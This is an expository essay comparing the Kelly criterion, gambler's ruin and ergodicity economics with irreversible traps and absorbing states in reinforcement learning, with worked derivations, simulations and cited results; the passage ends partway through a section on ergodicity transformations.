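# Ergodicity economics, gambler's ruin and the Kelly criterion compared with traps in reinforcement learning

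## Compounding, ruin and absorbing states: the basic ideas

The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, is a rule for deciding how much money to stake on a favourable bet. A gambler who follows it chooses the stake that makes her wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets, which is usually much smaller than the stake with the highest expected winnings. Ergodicity economics, a research programme that the physicist Ole Peters started in 2011, applies the same idea to economics more broadly. Its supporters hold that someone facing a risk should care about what happens to one person's wealth over time, and that the usual average over all possible outcomes is often a bad guide to that. Both ideas are related to the gambler's ruin problem, which dates from the seventeenth century and concerns the chance that a player with limited money goes broke.

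Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its equivalent of going broke is a mistake that leaves the agent in a state where no later action can help. Researchers call these states traps. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error, which rules out traps. They object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

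Gamblers and machine-learning researchers describe such losses in different vocabularies, and much of the work of comparing them is translation.

### One gambler and many gamblers

In the summer of 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the pot in a dice game that the players had to break off early. They agreed that each player should get the expected value of his winnings. To calculate it, you list every way the game might have ended, multiply each payout by its probability, and add up the results. Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, describes this as an average over parallel universes, in which every possible fall of the dice happens somewhere. Physicists call such a collection of imagined copies an ensemble, so the expected value is also called the *ensemble average*.

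A *time average* is the average of one gambler's results over many rounds. A quantity is *ergodic* if its time average equals its ensemble average. For example, a thousand rolls of one fair die average about 3.5, and so do a thousand fair dice rolled once each.

The ensemble average of a process x is the mean over N copies at one moment, (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)/N. The time average is the mean of one copy over T successive moments, (x(1) + x(2) + … + x(T))/T. Ergodicity means that the two agree as N and T grow large. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) describes this agreement as the exception in real systems, although many statistical methods assume it.

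The habit of substituting an ensemble average for a time average comes from the physics of gases. Ludwig Boltzmann and James Clerk Maxwell wanted quantities such as pressure, which is a time average over many molecular impacts. They could not follow the molecules, so they averaged over an ensemble of possible states instead. Peters explains that this worked because the gases were in equilibrium, so the large-scale quantities of interest did not change with time. Compounding wealth is not in equilibrium, so this justification does not apply to it.

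*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) gives the standard illustration, a repeated toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, tails multiplies it by 0.6, and she plays each round with all her wealth. If she starts with $100, she has either $150 or $60 after one round, an average of $105. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36, which average $110.25. Her expected wealth grows by 5% a round for as long as she plays.

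However, *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) points out that only one of those four results leaves her ahead. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long run, heads and tails turn up about equally often, so she loses a tenth of her money every two rounds, or about 5.1% per round (a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949).

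Logarithms give the same answer in a form that carries over to other gambles. Wealth after many rounds is a product of factors, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, to which the law of large numbers applies. The average change in log wealth per round settles down, on almost every path, to

½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = −0.053.

This is the *time-average growth rate*, and e^−0.053 gives back the factor 0.949.

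After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about $13,150, but the median player, who has thrown 50 heads and 50 tails, has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and after 1,000 rounds only about one in 7,000 is. The expected value is correct, but it is large because of a very few players. At 100 rounds, more than half of it comes from those who threw at least 71 heads, about one player in 60,000. Someone who owned a share of every player's wealth would therefore have much more reason to like this game than a single player would.

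The result depends on how the gamble repeats. Under *multiplicative dynamics* each outcome multiplies current wealth, as above. Under *additive dynamics* each outcome adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For example, heads brings $50 and tails costs $40, whether the player is rich or poor. The average change is then $5 a round, both across the ensemble and, given enough time, along any single path. For each kind of dynamics, Peters and Gell-Mann look for a quantity whose expected value stays constant and whose time average converges to that value with probability one. The change in wealth qualifies under additive dynamics but not under multiplicative dynamics, where the change in log wealth does. Wealth itself qualifies under neither, because its expected value changes over time. "Ergodic" therefore describes a particular quantity under particular dynamics, and calling the economy or the world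 non-ergodic means little without naming the quantity.

Under additive dynamics, wealth can fall below zero. A player who starts with $100 and loses $40 on each tail owes $20 after three tails in a row. In most real games she would have to stop before going into debt, and the stopping rule changes the mathematics.

### Fixed stakes and the ruin formula

Pascal put a version of the gambler's ruin problem to Fermat in 1656, and Christiaan Huygens published it the following year. In the modern form, a player starts with i units of money and bets one unit each round, winning with probability p and losing with probability q = 1 − p. She stops when she has nothing left or reaches a target of N units. The problem is to find the probability that she ends with nothing.

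The University of Leeds lecture notes *Gambler's ruin* and Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, both solve this by looking one bet ahead. Write r(i) for the probability of ruin from i units. After one bet the player is simply someone with i + 1 or i − 1 units who is about to start, and how she came by them makes no difference. Hence

r(i) = p·r(i+1) + q·r(i−1), with r(0) = 1 and r(N) = 0.

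Since p + q = 1, the left-hand side equals p·r(i) + q·r(i). Regrouping the terms gives

r(i+1) − r(i) = (q/p)·[r(i) − r(i−1)].

So each extra unit of money changes the ruin probability by q/p times as much as the unit before it did. Let D stand for the first of these changes, r(1) − r(0). The rest are D(q/p), D(q/p)², and so on, a geometric series. All N of them together must carry the probability from 1 down to 0, so they sum to −1, and this fixes D at −(1 − q/p)/(1 − (q/p)^N). Adding the first i changes to r(0) = 1 yields the formula:

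r(i) = ((q/p)^i − (q/p)^N) / (1 − (q/p)^N).

In a fair game, where p = q, the changes are all equal and the answer is just 1 − i/N.

If the player has no target, she keeps betting for as long as she has money. When p is above one half, (q/p)^N approaches zero as N grows, so her chance of ever going broke is (q/p)^i. A player who wins 51% of her bets and starts with 10 units has a (49/51)^10 chance of ruin, about 67%, even though every bet has a positive expected value. With 100 units her chance of ruin would be under 2%, and she needs 116 to bring it below 1%. When p is one half or less, ruin is certain at any starting wealth. According to the Leeds notes, a player with i units who faces a house edge lasts i/(q − p) rounds on average, or 500 rounds if she has 10 units and a 49% chance of winning each bet. In a fair game, the expected number of rounds before ruin is infinite, even though ruin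 is certain.

The favoured player is safer when she has more betting units between her and zero, so she can reduce her risk of ruin by betting smaller. The mathematician Edward Thorp notes in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006) that always betting the minimum gives her the lowest chance of ruin but also the lowest expected gain. Betting everything every time gives her the highest expected gain, but at even money she then survives n rounds with probability pⁿ. A player who wins each round with probability 51% has about one chance in 840 of lasting ten rounds. The Kelly fraction, the share of wealth to bet that maximises expected log wealth, lies between these two extremes.

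The barrier at zero also makes the 51% player's change in wealth non-ergodic. Without the barrier, the change averages 0.02 units a round, both over time and across players. With it, the third of players who escape ruin still gain 0.02 units a round in the long run, while the two thirds who go broke gain nothing more. The ensemble average settles at about 0.0066 units a round, which matches no individual player's long-run average. A single absorbing state can therefore make a gamble non-ergodic even without compounding.

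### Going broke and shrinking away

Writers on gambling use the word "ruin" for two different events. The player in the gambler's ruin problem reaches zero and has to stop. The player with the 1.5-or-0.6 coin never has to stop. Her wealth decays towards zero but never reaches it, because six tenths of a positive sum is still positive.

The same difficulty arises in Thorp's analysis of a bettor who stakes a fixed fraction f of her current wealth at even money. After S wins and F losses, her starting capital X has become X(1 + f)^S (1 − f)^F, which stays above zero as long as f is less than one. Because ruin can no longer mean reaching zero, Thorp redefines it. The bettor is ruined if, for every positive amount, however small, the probability that her wealth is below that amount approaches one as the number of bets grows.

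A fixed-fraction bettor avoids reaching zero only if money is infinitely divisible. Thorp assumes that it is, and so does Breiman in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, who contrasts betting a small fixed fraction with staking everything on each toss, which leads to almost certain bankruptcy. Real money is divisible only down to the cent. The coin player who starts with $100 will typically have less than one cent after about 175 rounds, and if the smallest allowed bet is a cent, she can no longer play and her gradual decay has become literal ruin. Thorp concedes that a minimum bet makes literal ruin possible again, but calls the probability negligible when the minimum is small relative to the bankroll. That may reassure a bettor whose wealth tends to grow, but if her wealth tends to shrink, a larger bankroll only delays ruin.

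Still, it is clearer to reserve "ruin" for hitting the barrier and to call shrinking towards zero "decay", because recovery from decay remains possible. A coin player with one cent left can get back above $100 with 23 heads in a row, which has a probability of about one in eight million, whereas at zero wealth no run of heads helps. Decay follows from a negative growth rate, so a player can predict it from the terms of the bet. Ruin can happen even to someone whose bets are all favourable, like the 51% player, if she has a bad run before her wealth is far enough above the barrier.

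### States that cannot be left

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes as a loop. At each time step the agent observes the current state of its environment and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects them. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. In the usual formulation, the agent's goal is to maximise the expected total reward, which is an ensemble average.

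One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. If it searches on a low battery, it may run flat and someone has to rescue it. The robot then receives a reward of −3 and carries on with a full battery. It can make up this loss by collecting enough cans.

Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery, less one point for every time step the trip takes. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips on average. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, so the direct route looks better for a single trip. But a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually, and then it can make no more deliveries.

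Being destroyed is an *absorbing state*, which a University of Edinburgh tutorial describes as a state where every action leads straight back to the same state. An absorbing state isn't necessarily bad. The tutorial's example is a goal that the agent is trying to reach. In gambler's ruin, both ruin and the target are absorbing, as LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin* notes, and the player wants to end up at the target.

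A *trap* is a bad absorbing state or set of states. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on inferring an agent's rewards, defines a trap as a set of states that contains no goal and from which every action leads only to states in the set. For example, a robot at the bottom of a pit may be able to drive around and visit many states, but it cannot leave the pit.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time. *Regret* is the reward a reference policy, here the best possible one, would have collected minus the reward the learner collected. Kosoy's example has two states. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step and keeps the agent where it is, while action b moves it to the second state, where every action gives 0 forever. If the agent takes b after 100 steps, its regret is about 900 after 1,000 steps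 and nearly a million after a million steps. By contrast, the can-collecting robot that once ran flat stays a few cans behind however long it keeps working. This definition needs no list of goals, and it excludes states that the agent can never leave but that give as much reward as anywhere else.

The choice of reference matters too. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor, who may be imperfect. Both start in the same state and then follow separate paths, so the comparison includes every later reward the agent lost by crashing.

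In these terms, the bankrupt gambler and the wrecked robot are the same case. The gambler's wealth is the state, her actions are "bet" and "sit out", and her reward is the change in her wealth. At zero, both actions leave her at zero and pay nothing. Likewise, once the robot is in the "destroyed" state, it stays there with probability one and receives zero reward, whatever it does.

The robot and the gambler differ in their *hazard*, which is the probability of ruin in one step, given survival so far. On the direct route the robot's hazard is always 1% a trip, so its chance of surviving n trips is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below one half at the 69th trip and tends to zero. The 51% gambler's hazard depends on her wealth. It is 49% when she has one unit left and zero when she has more, and a third of such players build up their wealth and never go broke. Any constant hazard above zero makes eventual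 ruin certain, but a hazard that falls fast enough may not.

Expected values can account for the delivery robot's risk of ruin. The average for a single trip is misleading, but the usual objective is the expected total over all trips, which already leaves out the deliveries that a wrecked robot never makes. Over the same number of trips, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards. Over the same amount of time, which favours the direct route because it is twice as fast, the safe route takes the lead after about 1,900 time steps. An expected-value maximiser that plans far enough ahead will therefore avoid the crowd without using ergodicity, while one with a short horizon will take the direct route through it.

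A *growth criterion* is any rule that ranks policies by their time-average growth rate. It would remove the need to choose a horizon, since it depends on a single endless path. But it naturally applies to wealth that compounds, and the robot's points only add up. The coin toss, the best example in the criterion's favor, also has no state that the player cannot leave. Is a growth criterion still a principled objective for an agent that faces traps?

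## The case for betting to maximise growth

The growth criterion came from a problem in communication theory. John Kelly worked at Bell Labs, where Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information. Shannon's rate had a clear meaning only when senders encoded their messages suitably, and Kelly wanted an interpretation that did not depend on coding. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a private wire while she can still bet on them at even money.

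If the wire is always right, she bets everything and doubles her money each time. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still maximises her expected wealth, but the first wrong report leaves her with nothing. Kelly instead had her bet a fixed fraction of her wealth, and looked for the fraction with the highest growth rate. That rate, in logarithms to base 2, equals Shannon's rate of transmission. For example, a wire that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.029 bits a game, so her wealth can grow by about 2% a game (a factor of 2^0.029).

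This gambler maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth at every bet. Economists had used the logarithm since the eighteenth century to describe how much people value money, but Kelly wrote that he used it for an unrelated reason, which is that the law of large numbers applies to log wealth. His rule is for gamblers who reinvest their winnings. He also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest what he wins. This man should put his dollar on whatever has the highest expected value, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

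According to Ziemba and MacLean's *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, the economist Henry Latané independently proposed the same criterion to investors. Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, concluded in 1955–56 that it suited anyone who reinvests everything for the long run. Edward Thorp used it in blackjack and then in the stock market. His *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (1971) defends it as a way to reach a stated goal, ending up almost surely richer than anyone who follows an essentially different strategy. He thinks this goal is right for most institutional investors and for rich families who spend little of their wealth, and he accepts that people with other goals will want other rules.

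### The Kelly fraction

Suppose a bettor wins an even-money bet with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run a share p of her bets win, so her time-average growth rate is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f).

If she raises her stake slightly, her growth rate gains p/(1 + f) from the wins and loses q/(1 − f) from the losses. The gain shrinks and the loss grows as f rises, so g has a single peak where the two are equal. Solving p(1 − f) = q(1 + f) gives the Kelly fraction:

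f* = p − q = 2p − 1.

If p is one half or less, she should not bet at all.

With p = 0.6, the Kelly fraction is 20%, and the growth rate is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201, or about 2.0% a bet. Her wealth doubles about every 34 bets. The table shows what happens at other stakes if she starts with $100 and makes 100 bets.

| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Median final wealth | Expected final wealth |
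|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 30% | 1.5% | $437 | $33,900 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $78 | $220,000 |
| 50% | −3.4% | $3.34 | $1.4 million |
| 100% | minus infinity | $0 | $8.3 billion |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but growth turns negative above about 38.9%. According to Thorp, if a bettor stakes less than this critical amount, her wealth will, with probability one, eventually pass any level and stay above it. If she stakes more, her wealth decays towards zero, and if she stakes exactly the critical amount, it swings ever more widely up and down. Since every bet in the table is favourable, a bettor can lose nearly everything on good bets just by staking too much on each.

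The same method works for unequal gains and losses. If each unit staked gains b with probability p and loses a with probability q, the growth rate is p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − af). It peaks where pb/(1 + bf) = qa/(1 − af), which gives

f* = (pb − qa)/(ab).

The numerator is the expected gain per unit staked. When a losing bet costs the whole stake, a is 1 and the formula reduces to the edge divided by the odds.

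In the coin toss with factors 1.5 and 0.6, each unit staked gains 0.5 or loses 0.4, so the Kelly fraction is 0.05/(0.5 × 0.4), or 25%. A player who stakes a quarter of her wealth each round multiplies her wealth by 1.125 on heads and by 0.9 on tails. One head and one tail leave her 1.25% ahead, a growth rate of about 0.6% a round. After 100 rounds, the median player who starts with $100 has $186 if she stakes a quarter each round and 52 cents if she stakes everything. Her expected wealth, however, is $346 if she stakes a quarter and $13,150 if she stakes everything. The growth rate falls to zero if she stakes 50%.

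Kelly stakes can be large. A bettor who wins 99% of even-money bets should stake 98% of her wealth. Ziemba and MacLean describe an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of his wealth, but he invested 10%. They think a stake far below 97.5% was sensible, partly because he had other uses for the money and might have misjudged the probabilities.

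The rule is convenient because it requires no planning. Ferguson proves in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* that a bettor who wants the highest expected log wealth after n bets can maximise it one bet at a time, even if her chances change from bet to bet. She has no reason to save money today for a better bet tomorrow. Tomorrow's bet will add the same expected amount to her log wealth however much money she has, because she can stake the same fraction of it. This argument holds only if every bet is open to her at every level of wealth.

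### What Breiman proved

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who also bet fixed fractions, and he said the general case still needed a proof. The statistician Leo Breiman gave one in 1961 for independent repetitions of a game with finitely many outcomes. He let rival gamblers use any strategy, including one that changes the stakes in response to past results.

Breiman's theorem compares a Kelly bettor's wealth after n rounds, S*ₙ, with a rival's, Sₙ. With probability one, the ratio Sₙ/S*ₙ converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. A rival may end up ahead by some factor through luck, but that factor cannot grow without limit. If the amounts by which her expected log growth falls short of the maximum add up to infinity over all rounds, S*ₙ/Sₙ tends to infinity. This happens to any rival who always stakes a different fixed fraction, because she falls short by the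 same amount in every round.

Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, explain why Breiman used the ratio rather than just the growth rate. The growth rate can't distinguish a fortune that stays at $1 for ever from one that grows like e^√n, because it is zero for both. They extended Breiman's result to games with infinitely many possible outcomes and showed that the expected value of Sₙ/S*ₙ is at most 1 after any number of rounds. This bound supports the strategy less than it seems to, because in the even-money game the expected ratio is exactly 1 whatever the rival stakes. The inverse ratio, S*ₙ/Sₙ, distinguishes the strategies better, since its expected value is above 1 unless the two bettors play alike.

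Breiman also proved that, as the target wealth grows, the Kelly bettor's expected number of rounds to reach it becomes no greater than any other bettor's. For smaller targets, another strategy may be faster on average, but only by a limited number of rounds, and the same limit holds for every strategy and every target. The theorem excludes games in which all possible changes in log wealth are whole multiples of a single number, but this is rare in ordinary games. Thorp approximates the expected number of bets needed to multiply wealth by C as ln C divided by the growth rate. With a 60% chance of winning, a hundredfold gain takes about 229 bets at the Kelly stake and 306 at half that stake.

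Neither theorem implies that the Kelly stake is best for reaching a fixed target by a fixed deadline. Someone who needs to turn $1 into $1,024 in ten even-money bets must stake everything each time, and Thorp points out that the Kelly bettor cannot do it. Breiman showed, however, that in coin tossing the Kelly bettor's chance of reaching a target within n tosses gets arbitrarily close to the best possible chance as n grows. Cherubini (2025), in *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk*, argues that Kelly stakes are too large for most models of share prices, but he averages growth differently, so his result does not contradict Breiman's.

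Markowitz compared two investors who each keep to a fixed portfolio, one with the highest expected log return and the other with a lower one. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, quotes his conclusion: "with probability one, there comes a time such that forever after" the first investor is richer. Markowitz thought it fair to call this doing better in the long run. He added that this does not mean a particular investor, with a finite life and bills to pay soon, should hold the first portfolio.

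The theorem puts no limit on how long the Kelly bettor may take to pull ahead, and the wait can be very long. Thorp compares two people who bet on the same tosses of a 51% coin, one at the Kelly stake of 2% and the other at 1%. By his figures, the Kelly bettor has about a 69% chance of being ahead after 10,000 tosses, 84% after 40,000 and 98% after 160,000. With a 60% coin, the Kelly bettor reaches 84% against someone staking half as much after only about 390 tosses. Thorp argues that a slow advantage still matters. A player choosing between a game with a 1.1% edge and one with a 1% edge needs two million unit bets for an 84% chance that the better game pays more, yet nobody would tell her to pick the worse game. The argument is reasonable but limited, because choosing the better game has no downside, whereas staking 2% instead of 1% means accepting larger swings.

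Ferguson also presents a result by Robert Bell and Thomas Cover about a single bet. Two players each start with a dollar and try to finish with more than the other. Before betting, each may swap the dollar for a random sum that averages a dollar. A player who swaps it for a sum drawn uniformly between $0 and $2, and then stakes the Kelly fraction, loses at most half the time, whatever the opponent does. The player needs the swap because without it, an opponent who staked slightly more than the Kelly fraction would finish ahead whenever the bet won, which in a favourable game is more than half the time. The two players must also bet on the same toss. If they bet on separate tosses of a coin that wins 75% of the time, an opponent who keeps her dollar and stakes it all finishes ahead nine times in sixteen.

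None of this proves that growth is what everyone should want, as the economist Paul Samuelson insisted and Thorp agreed.

### Drawdowns and fractional Kelly

A Kelly bettor can expect some severe losses along the way. The size of these losses is easiest to calculate in the limit of many small bets, where her wealth moves almost continuously. Suppose each unit staked earns an average of m per unit of time with variance s², and money she holds back earns nothing. Her growth rate is then

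g = mf − s²f²/2.

The first term is the expected return and the second is the growth lost to fluctuations, which rises with the square of the stake. Growth is highest at f* = m/s², the Kelly fraction. If she stakes c times this fraction, her growth rate is c(2 − c) times the maximum. Her growth rate is therefore three quarters of the maximum at half the Kelly fraction and zero at twice the Kelly fraction.

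We can calculate the chance that her wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its starting level by finding a power a that keeps the expected value of W^(−a) constant, where W is her wealth divided by its starting level. If log wealth has mean growth g and variance v per unit of time, this expected value changes at a proportional rate of −ag + a²v/2, which is zero when a = 2g/v. At c times the Kelly fraction, g is (m²/s²)(c − c²/2) and v is c²m²/s², so a = 2/c − 1.

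Now follow her until her wealth first touches x. If it does, W^(−a) equals x^(−a) at that moment. If it never does, her wealth grows without limit and W^(−a) shrinks to zero. The expected value has to stay at 1, where it started, so the probability of touching x, multiplied by x^(−a), must equal 1. Hence

P(ever falling to x) = x^(2/c − 1).

The exponent is 1 at full Kelly and 3 at half Kelly, so the probability of ever falling to a fraction x of starting wealth is x at full Kelly and x³ at half Kelly. A full Kelly bettor therefore has a 50% chance of losing half her starting wealth at some point and a 10% chance of losing nine tenths of it, compared with 12.5% and 0.1% for a half Kelly bettor. Thorp derives the same law from the gambler's ruin formula by treating log wealth as the gambler's money. He also calculates that a full Kelly bettor has a two in three chance of doubling her money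 before halving it, while a half Kelly bettor has an eight in nine chance.

The law shows why nobody should stake more than the Kelly fraction. A bettor who stakes 1.5 times the Kelly fraction grows her money exactly as fast as one who stakes half the Kelly fraction, at three quarters of the maximum rate. But she has a 79% chance of losing half her starting money at some point, compared with 12.5% for the half Kelly bettor.

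Staking less than the full Kelly amount is a more reasonable choice. Thorp reports that most gamblers and investors he knows of strongly prefer half Kelly or close to it, and a smaller stake also leaves room for error if they have overestimated their edge. A half-Kelly bettor gives up a quarter of her growth rate in exchange for smaller losses along the way, and she can't determine from a theorem about growth whether that is a good exchange.

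Ziemba and Donald Hausch simulated the difference in 1986. Their bettor starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% edge. The bets range from an even-money one that she wins 57% of the time, with a Kelly stake of 14%, to a five-to-one bet that she wins 19% of the time, with a stake of 2.8%. Ziemba gives the results of 1,000 trials:

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
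| Mean final wealth | 48,135 | 13,069 |
| Highest | 483,883 | 111,770 |
| Lowest | 18 | 145 |
| Trials ending above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |
| Trials ending above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Trials ending above 500 | 916 | 990 |

At full Kelly the typical bettor finished with more than twice as much, but was almost three times as likely to finish with no profit. The unluckiest bettor went from 1,000 to 18, a loss of 98%, over 700 favourable bets. This is unsurprising, because the drawdown law implies that up to 18 in every 1,000 full Kelly bettors will fall that low at some point. Most bettors who suffer large losses recover. Half of all full Kelly bettors should lose half their money at some stage, but only 84 in the simulation finished with 500 or less. In a later rerun, the worst result was 4 at full Kelly and 587 at an eighth of the Kelly stake.

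Records from real markets are harder to interpret. Thorp used the Kelly criterion in his investment partnerships, which grew by about 20% a year for more than 28 years over about $80 billion of trades. He was also very good at finding mispriced securities, and the record does not separate the effect of that skill from the effect of his bet sizing. Ziemba counts Warren Buffett and George Soros as Kelly investors, but he infers this from their concentrated holdings and uneven monthly returns. Investors who bet the same way and failed would not appear on such a list.

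### How a Kelly bettor can go broke

A Kelly bettor who does not borrow never reaches zero, provided wealth is infinitely divisible. She maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any stake with even a tiny chance of leaving her with nothing therefore has an expected log wealth of minus infinity, which no possible gain can offset, so she never stakes everything on a bet she could lose.

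A minimum stake removes this protection. Ziemba assumes that such a bettor rounds her stakes down, so that at worst she is left with one unit of money and has to stop. In practice she may have to stop sooner. With a 60% coin and a $1 minimum, a 20% stake falls below the minimum once she has less than $5. If she started with $100, she has lost 95% of her money by then, and the chance of that is about 5% under the drawdown law. If she started with $10,000, the chance is about one in 2,000. Betting half Kelly also reduces the risk. Her smaller stakes reach the minimum sooner, at $10, but her chance of falling that far from $100 is about one in 1,000.

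Borrowing is more dangerous, because an investor who borrows can lose more than she has. Using rough historical figures for the American stock market, Thorp calculates a Kelly stake of 2.22 times the investor's wealth, which means borrowing $1.22 for every dollar of her own. For shares in Berkshire Hathaway, he gets 6.22 times. Both figures assume that prices move smoothly and that she can adjust her holdings at every instant. But in October 1987 the market fell 23% in a day. A fall of that size would cost an investor with the lower stake about half her wealth, while one with the higher stake would lose everything and still owe 43% of what she used to have. Thorp calls the higher stake inadvisable. A bettor who included such a day when calculating her expected log wealth would never choose that stake, so the error is in the model of prices, not in the Kelly criterion.

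Ziemba and MacLean simulated 40 years of investing in shares, with one adjustment a year and 3,000 runs for each stake. The smooth-price formula gave a stake of about 153% of wealth. All the investors who staked 80% stayed solvent, and the worst of them finished with 701. Among those who staked 160%, the average final wealth was 182,645, but the worst finished 133,456 in debt.

Fixed living costs can ruin even a cautious bettor who never borrows. A proportional stake shrinks with her wealth, but her rent stays the same. Suppose she bets on the 60% coin at the Kelly stake and must withdraw $2 after every bet. With $1,000, the withdrawals matter little because her wealth grows by about $20 a bet. At around $100, they cancel her growth. Below that her wealth tends to fall, and below $50 even her expected winnings no longer cover the withdrawals. Unless she has a lucky run, she will eventually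 be unable to pay. She also can't treat each bet separately, because her wealth today affects whether she can bet tomorrow.

Browne (2011), in *Survival and Growth with a Liability*, studies an investor in this position, who has to withdraw money at a fixed rate however little she has left. In *Theory of Dynamic Portfolio Choice for Survival Under Uncertainty*, a similar investor must withdraw at least a subsistence amount in every period, and the objective is to maximise her long-run probability of survival rather than growth.

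## The case from ergodicity economics

Kelly and Breiman worked out what happens to people who bet to maximise the growth of their wealth, and Thorp accepted that some people have other goals. Ergodicity economists go further and argue that anyone who prefers more wealth to less should maximise its time-average growth rate, because she will live through only one sequence of events. The main authors are Ole Peters, his former colleague Alexander Adamou and the late Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in particle physics.

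Ergodicity economists criticize expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk in economics. In that theory, each person has a utility function, which measures how much she values each level of wealth, and she chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is still an ensemble average. Peters (2019) objects in *The ergodicity problem in economics* that nobody lives "spread out across a multiverse" and collects the average result of all her copies.

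In his 2011 paper, Peters accepts the ensemble average only when many people really do share their winnings or when the quantity is ergodic. In *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), he explains the difference by which limit is taken first. Suppose N people each play the coin game with factors 1.5 and 0.6 for T rounds, and we average their final wealth. If we let N go to infinity first, the average grows by 5% a round. If we fix N, however large, and let T go to infinity, the average eventually shrinks by about 5.1% a round, because even the luckiest of the N players eventually loses wealth at that rate. Peters and Gell-Mann note that the group size needed to keep up with the expected value grows exponentially with time.

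Many important choices happen only once, but Peters and Gell-Mann argue that almost all gambles still affect what a person can do later, since someone who loses her house cannot bet it again. Their exception is a player who tosses a coin and then dies, and they say their methods are not meant for her.

### From a gamble to a growth rate

Peters and Adamou set out the programme in *An Introduction to Ergodicity Economics*, published in June 2025. The Santa Fe Institute, where Peters is a professor, calls it the first textbook in the field. Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, applies ergodicity economics to game theory and reports the field's two starting points. The first is the definition of a gamble as a list of possible payoffs, with their probabilities and a duration. The second is the decision axiom that people seek to maximise the time-average growth rate of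 their wealth.

The duration matters even when nothing is uncertain. Peters compares a job that pays $12,000 a year with one that pays $2,000 a month. Each payment from the second job is smaller, but dividing the change in wealth by the time it takes shows that the second job is better. To compare savings accounts that pay 4% a year and 1% a month, we divide the change in the logarithm of wealth by time instead, because savings compound. In both cases the right measure is the one that stays constant as wealth grows.

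When chance makes the growth rate fluctuate, the method is similar. The decision-maker first specifies how her wealth, x, changes from one round to the next. She then looks for an increasing function of wealth, v(x), whose changes are ergodic. Peters and Adamou call this function the *ergodicity transformation*. She chooses the option with the highest expected change in v per unit of time. She can use an expected value here because it equals the average she will experience over time on her own path.

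Under additive dynamics, each round adds an independent random amount D to her wealth W, so after T rounds

W(T) = W(0) + D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T.

If we subtract W(0) and divide by T, the law of large numbers gives

[W(T) − W(0)]/T → E[D],

where E stands for the expected value. The changes in wealth are already ergodic. The transformation is therefore linear, v(x) = x, and she should maximise her expected gain in dollars.

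Under multiplicative dynamics, each round multiplies her wealth by an independent random factor r:

W(T) = W(0) · r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T.

Changes in dollars are no longer ergodic, but changes in log wealth are, as in the coin toss:

[ln W(T) − ln W(0)]/T → E[ln r].

The transformation is therefore v(x) = ln x, and she should maximise the expected change in log wealth. So she should accept the coin toss if it stakes the same dollar amounts in every round, and refuse it if it stakes the same percentages of her wealth.

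*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) justifies maximising the growth of v with a criterion based only on wealth. She should prefer one option to another if, given enough time, it leaves her richer with a probability as close to one as she likes. Since v rises whenever wealth does, being ahead in v is the same as being ahead in wealth. Peters and Adamou need v only because compounding wealth has no finite growth rate in dollars per year. Their criterion is close to what Markowitz meant by doing better in the long run.

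Peters and Adamou extend the method to any wealth that moves continuously in small random steps. Suppose the typical size of a step is b(x) when wealth is x. The transformation has to turn these into steps of equal size everywhere, so it must be steep where the steps are small and shallow where they are large:

v′(x) = constant / b(x).

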